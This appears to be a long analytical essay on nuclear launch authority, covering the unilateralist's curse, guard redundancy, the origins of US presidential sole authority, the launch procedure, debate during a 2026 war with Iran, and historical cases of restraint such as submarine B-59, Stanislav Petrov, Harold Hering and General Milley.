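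Economists have studied the same choice in organisations that decide which projects to accept. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, in which every level must approve a project, with polyarchies, in which any one of several decision-makers can accept it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison to committees, which can require a number of votes between one and all, as the two-of-three rule does. It mentions the hours that committees spend on decisions as a drawback. That delay is likely to be a bigger problem for a president facing incoming missiles, who has only minutes to decide, than for a company.

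Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that independent authority is risky even when everyone has good intentions. In their model, several people each estimate the value of an action, and anyone who thinks it is beneficial can go ahead. Their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic one determines whether the action happens. In one example, the action is harmful and the typical error in people's estimates is as large as the harm, so each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

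This result does not depend on self-interest, so choosing more public-spirited commanders would not remove the problem. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more cautious as the number of others who could act increases. An officer with advance permission to use nuclear weapons might reason that if the case for firing were good, some of the other commanders would probably see it too. This may be hard in practice, because an officer who has lost communications cannot find out what the others think.

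The same reasoning applies to a group in which any member can block an action, such as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The most pessimistic member decides, so good actions happen too rarely. Requiring two keys has this weakness, which is why the formula for failure has the same form as the one for ten independent commanders.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to the general recommendation and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. People who acted without permission may well have done more good than harm overall. That is a good reason to be wary of applying the principle to science or journalism, but a weaker reason in the case of nuclear weapons, where the harm from one mistaken launch could outweigh the good from a great many independent acts.

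### How extra guards can reduce safety

Adding people can also change how the others behave. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. One of the new guards might be working for the attackers and disable the whole defence from inside. Guards might also work less hard because they expect others to step in, which Sagan calls *social shirking*. Managers who feel safer might take more risks, which he calls *overcompensation*.

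There is some reason to take the first danger seriously. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

Sagan modeled shirking by assuming that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, but five are only about 56% effective, and six are completely ineffective. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that this collapse depends on subtracting 15 points each time. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. Bunn thought this more plausible because experienced managers do use large guard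 forces, and added that a larger force allows a two-person rule for the guards themselves. Neither model uses data on real guards, and Bunn suggested collecting some from mock attacks.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two, shared failure and shirking. The simulation started from Sagan's own assumptions, so it shows that his argument is consistent, but not that real guards behave this way.

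Shirking matters for missile crews because an officer who copies a colleague adds no protection, and wrongful approval goes back to 1%. A sleeping officer cannot watch a colleague either. Blair says crews had long slept on duty in violation of the two-person rule, and the Air Force tolerated it. By his account, sleep was also the reason the real unlock codes arrived in 1977. The Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by having fewer crews, who would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap and removed the codes from the control centres to make up for the weaker rule. The new lock was probably a better safeguard than an exhausted second officer, but the Air Force offset some of the added safety by relaxing another protection, much as one would expect from Sagan's third mechanism.

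### A genuine order can still be wrong

All these safeguards check that an order is genuine, but none checks whether it is wise. If a false alarm led a president to order retaliation, as Blair (2018) warns could happen, the codes in the message would still be correct.

The arithmetic above counts such an order as valid, so the relevant number is *b*. With the illustrative figures, the squadron would fail to carry out the president's mistaken order only about once in 84,000 times. Officers who wanted to judge the order for themselves would have almost no information, because the message contains a plan, a time and some codes but no reasons. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

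## The American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons

Launch crews cannot judge whether an order is wise because the American system leaves that judgement to the president. In 1945, however, the military issued the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and President Truman took control of the weapon only after both cities had been destroyed.

### How Truman took the decision from the generals

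Truman learned of the bomb project when he became president in April 1945. In the memorandum Truman read at his first full briefing, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, already assumed that the United States would use the bomb and that Japan would be the target. Knight-Boyle traces the strike order that followed. On 22 July General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told his deputy to prepare a directive. Groves wrote it, Marshall and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it, and on 25 July the deputy sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the bombers. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so nobody had to ask the president before each bomb.

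Truman knew of the plan and could have stopped it. He insisted in his memoirs that the final decision had been his, but Groves described his role as "one of noninterference".

On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memorandum that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on it that the bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". That day Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, a cabinet member, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Japan had offered to surrender that morning, and Knight-Boyle thinks the offer was probably part of Truman's reason for stopping.

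The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear weapons from the Army to a civilian commission, which would hand them to the armed forces on the president's order. The act did not require the president to approve each use, which was a serious gap because the bombs had no locks and anyone who held one could detonate it. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the question of who should hold the bombs, and favoured the military. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted a paper, NSC-30, which left that decision to the president.

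Sole authority therefore began as a restraint on generals. Speed is very unlikely to have been the reason for it, since the head of the Strategic Air Command said in 1948 that a single bomber might need up to five days to take off. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947, and no other country had any until 1949. The lack of a check on the president may have seemed a minor drawback when the arsenal was tiny and the president was the person trying to avoid using it.

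Truman also turned down a form of joint consent. Under a 1943 agreement, neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. The 1946 act ended that agreement. In December 1950, after Truman had spoken publicly about possible nuclear use in Korea, Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later presidents promised to consult allies when circumstances allowed, but none accepted a rule that would let an ally block an order. In 1962, the United States told its NATO partners it would consult them "if time permits".

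### What the law says and leaves out

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armed forces and make rules for them, and makes the president their commander in chief. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, most legal experts take this to mean that Congress decides how to organise and equip the forces while the president makes tactical decisions, though the line between the two is not always clear. The main nuclear statute still uses its 1946 wording. It lets the president transfer weapons to the military for such use as the president "deems necessary in the interest of national defense", but it governs custody and does not specify who must agree to a strike.

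Lawyers and officials disagree about where sole authority comes from. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle thinks it rests largely on policy tradition. Congress could change a tradition more easily than a constitutional power. The Pentagon instruction that names the president as the sole authority is not public.

The executive branch claims that a president may use force without Congress if it serves important national interests and is too limited in nature, scope and duration to count as a war. A large nuclear strike on a country at peace would be hard to describe that way. But the executive branch has also claimed at times that Congress cannot limit what a president does in national self-defence, which would give a president who expected an attack considerable discretion to use force.

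The law of armed conflict also applies to nuclear strikes. An attack must be necessary for a military purpose, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Officers must refuse unlawful orders, but military rules generally let them assume an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal".

Proportionality may permit a strike that kills millions of civilians. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official who worked on nuclear strategy, told Knight-Boyle that killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. The president would have to show that the strike would have that effect. Military lawyers would almost certainly give an opinion, but the president would have to satisfy only the officers in the chain of command, and no court would review the order beforehand.

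### From the warning to the order

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never problem, distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. The launch system is designed for the first situation, in which sensors indicate an attack.

Planning begins long before any attack. Each president keeps or replaces the previous guidance on what nuclear strikes should achieve. Planners at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, turn that guidance into options, which lawyers review. The options are in the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a 40-pound briefcase called the football. President Carter found the book too dense to use in a hurry, so planners reduced it to a list that one former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. A president can also ask for an option not on the list. Strategic Command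 could prepare a small strike fairly quickly, but a new plan involving hundreds of weapons would take longer than a crisis allows.

When satellites detect a launch, the data go at once to Strategic Command in Nebraska, the air defence command in Colorado and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there judge how likely the attack is to be real. They would normally bring in increasingly senior people before contacting the president, but in an apparent massive attack they would probably contact the president immediately.

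The president then joins an *emergency conference*, usually with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. These advisers describe the attack and possible responses. Some might be unreachable in a sudden attack, and the president does not have to ask for their advice or follow it. If the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon command centre convenes a *decision conference* to choose, verify and send an order.

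In *A Sobering Duty*, a study of presidents and nuclear launch authority for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kos and Gibbons (2025) say consultation is required in practice. The president cannot launch anything without contacting a command centre, where people could argue against a strike.

To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card known as the biscuit. The codes on the card only prove who is speaking, although people often call them the nuclear codes. The command centre then turns the president's choice into the encoded message that goes to the crews.

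| Step | Reported time | What other people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch | Almost at once | Officers judge whether the warning is credible |
| Officers notify the president | Possibly minutes after the launch | Officers decide whom to call first |
| President consults and decides | Less than ten minutes | Advisers can object, but nobody has a veto |
| Command centre verifies and sends the order | About one minute | Officers check identity and must refuse an illegal order |
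| Crews receive the order | Seconds | Crews check that the order is genuine |
| Missiles are ready to fire | About two minutes on land, 15 on submarines | Nobody can recall a missile once it has left |

If the president initiates the call to the military, the steps are much the same but without the deadline. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, says he would have asked why the president was calling about nuclear weapons, whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If the answers were unsatisfactory, he would expect officers to ask for more information and bring in others. He can't imagine them replying "You got it, boss" to an illegal order, though he accepts that it is theoretically possible.

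Such questions would be a real obstacle to a president acting on impulse, who might calm down or fail to explain the order, but less of one to a president who had prepared an argument for the strike.

### Presidents who held back

The main historical argument for sole authority is that presidents have used it cautiously. In 1954 some members of the Eisenhower administration considered nuclear strikes in Vietnam to help French forces at Dien Bien Phu. Eisenhower told them, "You boys must be crazy." In October 1962 the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise bombing attack on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy. The proposed raid was not nuclear, but it could easily have started a war between two nuclear powers.

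Kos and Gibbons examined every administration from Truman's to Biden's and found that briefings on nuclear war horrified many presidents. Eisenhower said that one war plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". When Nixon took office, the most limited option in the main plan used 1,750 weapons. Kos and Gibbons suggest that bearing the responsibility alone sobers presidents and may have strengthened the norm against using nuclear weapons first.

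That is plausible but hard to establish, because all of these presidents had sole authority, so there is nobody to compare them with. Much of their horror seems to have come from learning in briefings what the weapons would do, and a president who needed someone else's agreement would have received the same briefings.

The examples also support a narrower conclusion than defenders of sole authority need. Kennedy prevented an attack by saying no, and his refusal would still have been enough if the rules had required both the president and a general to agree. The Cuban crisis is therefore a good reason to prevent generals from attacking without the president's consent, but it does not show that the president's consent alone should be enough.

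Presidents were not always the cautious ones. Eisenhower considered nuclear attacks on China over Korea and Taiwan, and tried to persuade the British of their value. Until 1968, standing orders told commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson changed the orders after every adviser at a meeting that October recommended it.

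Nixon said years later that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times, including over border disputes involving China. Kos and Gibbons conclude that no president has seriously contemplated using them first against another nuclear-armed state. China already had nuclear weapons when Nixon was president, so their conclusion depends partly on how seriously one takes his recollection.

### Lost codes and unfit presidents

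Several presidents have lost track of the equipment they would need to order a nuclear strike. President Clinton reportedly lost his code card for months, and President Carter reportedly sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit. President Ford left the nuclear football on Air Force One. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff removed his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI later recovered it. A missing card might delay retaliation, but it would not by itself cause a launch.

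The shooting also exposed a weakness of relying on one person. Vice President George H. W. Bush was in Texas. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wrongly told reporters that the Constitution placed him next in line after the vice president, and declared that he was in charge at the White House. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered bomber crews to stay close to their aircraft, and the two men argued about whether Weinberger had raised the nuclear alert level. This confusion arose even though the Twenty-fifth Amendment had clearly set out since 1967 how a vice president takes over from a president who cannot serve.

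Impaired judgement is a more direct danger. Kennedy took strong pain medication, and Nixon drank heavily and behaved erratically before he resigned. Reagan's doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office, and it is unclear whether the disease affected him in his final years as president. Bunk's *The President’s Weapon*, an excerpt from an essay on launch authority, says that nearly every president has had moments of instability and perhaps impaired judgement. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in 1974 and General Milley in 2021 were worried enough to ask officers to contact them about any nuclear order, though neither could have vetoed one.

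None of these presidents ordered a nuclear strike while impaired. This offers little reassurance, because a safeguard against a rare disaster can be missing for decades before anyone needs it.

In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority. Majorities also wanted Congress and military leaders to have a greater role in the decision, although Truman had taken control to keep the bomb away from overeager officers. Many Americans still approved of a nuclear strike in the survey experiments about Iran, so unease with sole authority is not the same as opposition to nuclear use.

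### An erratic president in wartime

Kehler calls a sudden peacetime order the "most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". Weaver is not very worried about it either, but he told Knight-Boyle that there is little protection against "the president being erratic in a war".

In peacetime, officers would want to know why the president was asking about nuclear weapons, but during a war they would already know. War also gives the president the widest powers as commander in chief and makes it easier to argue that a strike is necessary and proportionate. A bad order would look more like an ordinary one, so the officers' questions would be less likely to stop it. Weaver's concern deserves some weight because he knows the system from the inside and defends several other parts of it.

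The war with Iran brought this concern into public debate. i24NEWS's *30 House Democrats Demand Transparency on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities Amid Iran War* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. On 7 April, President Trump gave Iran until 8 pm Washington time to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route. He wrote on social media, "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again," adding that he did not want this to happen but it probably would.

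Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the United States had "tools in our toolkit" that it had not yet decided to use, and that the president could decide to use. Republic World's *'Whole Civilisation Will Die'* cites a Guardian report that some of Trump's current and former advisers increasingly feared a nuclear strike. The White House denied that Vance had implied a nuclear strike. But when the news agency AFP asked whether Trump was prepared to use a nuclear weapon, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied, "Only the President knows where things stand and what he will do", according to TAG24's *White House says "only the president knows" what he'll do in Iran*.

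Trump's post did not mention nuclear weapons. India TV's *White House denies considering nuclear strikes on Iran after Trump's strong warning* (2026) notes that he had repeatedly threatened to attack power plants and bridges. Conventional bombing on that scale could also have done terrible harm. His advisers' fears were evidence of how they saw Trump, not of any preparation for a strike. No public evidence has emerged that he gave a nuclear order or convened a decision conference to discuss one.

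He later ruled out nuclear use several times. On 23 April, after extending a ceasefire, he said "No, I wouldn't use it" (Silverio, 2026, *Trump Takes Dropping Nukes on Iran Off the Table*). On 31 August, after new exchanges of fire, he called the idea "a stupid question" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*). He gave a similar assurance in October.

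Neither the threats nor the assurances bind the president. Leavitt's answer was evasive, but it described sole authority fairly accurately. Congress and the public have to work out one man's intentions from his posts and interviews. If an order needed a second person's agreement, they would at least have someone else to question.

In June, former White House officials Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake argued in the Los Angeles Times that the risk of a president ordering a nuclear attack had never been greater. They cited Trump's outbursts, his willingness to start a war without Congress, and his power to replace officers who refused an order. These are good reasons for concern, but they do not show that the risk is greater than in the past. Eisenhower and Nixon considered using nuclear weapons in several crises, and much of what historians know about those discussions became public only later.

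A president may also want to seem dangerous. Nixon told an aide that he wanted North Vietnam to believe "We can't restrain him when he's angry", and he called this the *madman theory*. In October 1969 he put nuclear forces on a higher alert, hoping the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to negotiate. The theory relies on sole authority, because the threat is less frightening if someone else must approve the order. The benefits are doubtful. Eisenhower believed that nuclear threats had helped end the Korean War, but Kos and Gibbons consider this unproven, and the war in Vietnam continued for years after Nixon's alert. An enemy who believes the threat might also decide to strike first.

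### Smaller weapons and a more willing president

While the war continued, the Pentagon was working on more limited ways to use nuclear weapons. On 5 August, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, previewed a review of nuclear strategy. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), he wants "rationally employable, limited options" that might keep a war from escalating out of control. This probably means more types of *tactical* nuclear weapon, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield and have a shorter range and usually a smaller yield. The review concerns possible regional wars with Russia or China, and began before Trump's post about Iran.

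Presidents have long wanted options for smaller nuclear strikes. Kennedy asked for them, and in January 1974 Nixon formally ordered the military to prepare some, yet the war plan issued in 1976 still had none. Planners in the Strategic Air Command preferred a massive attack and told civilian officials that they had "no need to know" the details. Civilians in the Pentagon gained real control over targeting only after 1985. For decades, then, unelected officers largely determined the options from which the president alone could choose. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* warns that giving one person the power to launch also gives great influence to whoever supplies that person's information.

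Colby argues that an enemy may not believe a president would start an all-out nuclear war over a regional conflict. He said that the existing strategic options could lead to a catastrophe far out of proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, that political leaders would refuse to use them. The Insider's *NBC*, a Russian summary of the American network's report on the review, quotes a senior defence official as saying that the new strategy would strengthen deterrence by adding realistic options without taking any away from the president.

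The refusal that worries Colby is the same restraint that Kos and Gibbons found in the historical record. If presidents have held back because every option was horrifying, a less horrifying option might make them less reluctant. A small weapon may also look moderate beside the larger ones on the president's list, as the smaller bomb seems to have done in the survey experiments. But a president who feels compelled to respond to a limited nuclear attack would do far less harm with one small weapon than with hundreds of large ones, if the war stopped there.

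Weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was "no way to prevent escalation" once a country used nuclear weapons. Nobody has tested this claim in a war between nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) also disputes the need for new weapons, since the United States already has at least two tactical types and is developing others. But it welcomes another part of the review, which would reportedly place less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire. That aim gives the enemy a reason to launch early.

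Colby and the head of Strategic Command said official policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons would not change. They said little about whether the new weapons would be for starting a nuclear conflict or only for responding to one. Under sole authority, the president could order their use in either case.

On 24 November, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, urging him to drop the plans. They warned that weapons which leaders "may perceive to be more 'usable'" would increase the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war, according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2026). *Мал да опасен*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, adds that the Pentagon had refused the senators' earlier request for information about its programme to develop new weapons faster. According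 to Defense Daily, they have now asked for a classified briefing and for written answers by 15 December.

Congress has no vote on an individual strike, but it decides whether to pay for the weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of this year's main defence bill recommends authorising new tactical nuclear weapons that could be launched from aircraft and from the ground.

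## People in the chain of command who held back, from 1962 to 2021

Defenders of sole authority who expect officers to refuse an insane order can cite some famous cases of restraint, but none of the people involved had received a national leader's order to use nuclear weapons. In 1962 an officer on a Soviet submarine calmed a captain who wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and in 1983 another Soviet officer dismissed a false missile warning. In the United States, a missile officer questioned the launch procedure in 1973, and senior officials took precautions in the last days of two presidencies.

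### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, which soon blockaded the island, did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October its ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow, but the submarine commanders later said they never received the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

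Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, described what followed in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The explosions continued for about four hours. The temperature was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that war might already have started. Then he consulted Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was also aboard. He then decided to surface.

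A second dangerous moment came on the surface that night. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired their cannon. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in a 2012 interview that Savitsky thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The signal was an apology from the destroyer *Cony*, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*.

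Whether Arkhipov could have vetoed a launch depends on who had the authority to use the nuclear torpedo, and the sources disagree about that. Isachenkov (2002), in *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, summarised a book by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who wrote that only the defence minister could authorise its use. A similar rule seems to have applied on B-130, another of the submarines. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, recount that when its captain ordered the torpedo tubes prepared, the officer guarding the nuclear weapon warned that arming it required permission from headquarters. But the National Security Archive reported in 2012 that the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Such instructions would have been a form of predelegation.

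In the best-known version, three officers on B-59 had to agree to fire. *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a press report, says Orlov told a 2002 conference in Havana that two of them wanted to fire and Arkhipov said no. In a news article reposted by the National Security Archive, Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the Archive's Russian programmes, also says that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. The review of Plokhy's book describes an agreement among the three to vote, but says Plokhy does not confirm that they voted. Orlov's published recollections mention only a consultation. Arkhipov may well have had a veto, but the evidence that he used one is thin. There is better evidence that he talked the captain out of a mistake.

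Historians and witnesses also dispute how close Savitsky came to firing. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given such an order. Orlov himself thought an accident was the greater danger. The National Security Archive (2022) says that several officers' accounts confirm the order, but that none of those officers witnessed the exchange on the tower. It also says the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. But that officer, Anatoly Leonenko, remembered passing on an instruction to prepare to fire, according to the review of Plokhy's book. Peace News, a campaigning newspaper, suggests that the accounts may be compatible because Savitsky gave the order twice, once under water and once on the surface.

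Savitsky died before the story came out. Arkhipov's only known public statement is a talk he gave in 1997, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He did not mention his own part or any order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and he accused the newspaper that first told the story of trying to defame the Soviet military. But he said the captain could have ordered a dive on instinct, and that nobody would then have stopped to ask whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 leaves out the incident, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that they meant to keep it secret.

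Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo prepared, since three men who were on board say so. Once the submarine was on the surface, Arkhipov seems to have made a difference because of where he was standing. He was as exhausted and as cut off from Moscow as the captain, but he stayed on the tower a little longer and saw the signal. If he had gone down the stairs first, both men might have believed they were under attack.

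### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a time of high tension, when the United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe. The bunker's computers, which analysed satellite data for signs of a launch from American missile fields, reported the launch of one Minuteman missile and then four more.

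Petrov judged the warning false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later said his main reason was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

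Petrov had no authority to launch, although many popular accounts describe him as the man who decided not to. His job was to assess the satellite data and report to his superiors, and the decision to retaliate belonged to the Soviet leadership. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that several layers of command stood between Petrov and that decision. Podvig also says that the alerts moved up the system automatically and that nobody would have launched on that information alone, as Korducki (2025) reports in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

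Bruce Blair, the former American missile officer, was less confident. He thought that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to respond. Podvig's account of the procedure is better, and the radars would still not have supported an alarm that Petrov confirmed. But Blair worried that frightened leaders might not wait for the radars, and nobody can test that now. Petrov at least made it less likely that they would have to decide whether to retaliate.

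Petrov's reasoning could have failed in other circumstances. A small attack meant to kill the leadership might also have begun with a few missiles, and an officer who dismissed it because there were so few would have deprived the country of its warning. Petrov was right partly because he knew how unreliable the new satellites were.

The incident remained secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the retired commander of the Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed it. Petrov's account of his reasons comes from interviews he gave years later. According to Russia Matters, Votintsev praised Petrov at first, but investigators then pressed Petrov about why he had not written everything down at the time. Petrov thought an official reward would have been awkward, because someone would then have had to take the blame for the faulty system.

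### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam before the Air Force began training him for Minuteman launch duty. In late 1973, as the Watergate scandal grew under President Richard Nixon, Hering asked an instructor how he could know that an order to launch his missiles had come from a sane president.

Hering had no authority to reject a launch order once he had confirmed its codes. He assumed there were checks higher up and wanted to know what they were. The Air Force took him off the course and, although he asked for other duties, moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". At a board of inquiry, the Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service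 in 1975 and became a truck driver.

The discharge is well documented, but the two sides disagreed about whether Hering would have carried out a real order. General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command in the mid-1970s, said that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the key. Hering insisted that he would have obeyed, though with a troubled conscience if nobody could tell him about the checks.

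The Air Force had a practical reason to insist on obedience. If every launch officer first had to be satisfied about the president's state of mind, retaliation would depend on the private opinions of people who had never met the president. But the Air Force could have insisted on obedience and still answered his question by admitting that no procedure tested the president's sanity. Other officers could see what happened to a colleague who asked, which makes it harder to believe that crews would act as a check on a bad order.

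### Schlesinger and Milley

In August 1974, as Nixon was about to resign, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out an unusual order from the president, including a nuclear one. Newspapers reported within weeks that Schlesinger had been closely monitoring orders to the forces. The details about nuclear weapons come largely from later recollections, and no written instruction has become public.

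Schlesinger had no legal power to add this step, and Kissinger, as secretary of state, was outside the military chain of command. In practice the instruction might still have worked for a while. An officer who received a strange order late at night could have called a senior official, and even an hour's delay might have been enough for Nixon's aides or cabinet to step in. But if the officers had refused to act until Schlesinger approved, he would have given himself a secret veto over the elected president. In a real attack, the call could have used up the few minutes available for a response.

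General Mark Milley's case is better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned Milley to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. The same day, Milley went over the launch procedure with senior officers from the Pentagon's command centre. *Peril* (2021), by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that Milley told the officers to follow the procedure whatever anyone said, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each of them confirm that they understood.

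Milley told the Senate that September that he had wanted to refresh everyone's memory of the process and had not tried to put himself in the chain of command. If that is accurate, he asked only for the chance to advise that the procedure already gave him. Schlesinger had reportedly gone further by asking officers to check with him before they acted. An officer who held back a valid order because Milley was not on the call would still have been disobeying the president. Milley's meeting probably improved his chances of hearing of an order in time to argue against it, and made the officers under him more alert. If Trump had listened to him and still insisted, Milley would have had no further lawful power to stop the launch.

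### The law on refusing an order

Officers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but they may presume that most orders are lawful, and military law makes obeying safer for the individual. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the armed forces' guide to their criminal law, anyone who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so at their own peril. In wartime, the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is death. But someone who carries out an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

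A launch crew is poorly placed to judge whether a strike is lawful, because its message gives no reasons for the strike. A strike on the same targets might be lawful in reply to a nuclear attack but unlawful against a country at peace. Knight-Boyle notes that the lawyers who review the prepared strike options also review, more quickly, any option that planners put together during a crisis. This probably keeps some illegal plans from reaching the president. It also gives the crew another reason to presume that any order it receives is lawful, although a lawyer who approved a plan last year could not have known the circumstances in which a president would use it.

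Any effective refusal would therefore have to come from the few senior officers who know why the president wants to strike. General Kehler told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that the military does not follow orders blindly. He said that if he had thought an order was illegal, he would have replied that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly. Days later General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said he would tell the president that such an order was illegal. He expected the president to ask what would be legal, and they would then work out other options.

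Kehler's confidence has some basis, because the officers on the call with the president would be experienced and would know whether an attack was under way. Relying on informal refusal also has an advantage over requiring a second signature, because it would cause almost no delay in a real attack. Officers would have little reason to object, and nobody would have to wait for a missing official.

But both generals were describing illegal orders, and a disastrous order may be legal. Wellerstein took the hearing testimony to show that the military saw the issue narrowly, as a matter of the law of armed conflict, and had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted. He also doubts that a dangerous president would be obviously insane. Mental illness can be subtle and methodical, and a sane president urged on by warlike advisers may make a terrible decision in a crisis. Officers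 watching for a madman might not realise in either case that they should refuse.

The political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman, in *The President and the Bomb* (2018), objected to relying on disobedience at all. They thought it was unreliable, because the military trains its members to obey and an officer would have to break that habit under extreme pressure. They also thought it would damage civilian control, since generals who learn to choose which nuclear orders to follow might do the same with a president's other orders. Wellerstein similarly argues that the norm of civilian control is now so strong in the United States that officers would be extremely reluctant to block an order except in the most extreme situations. Betts and Waxman preferred a formal check by civilian officials.

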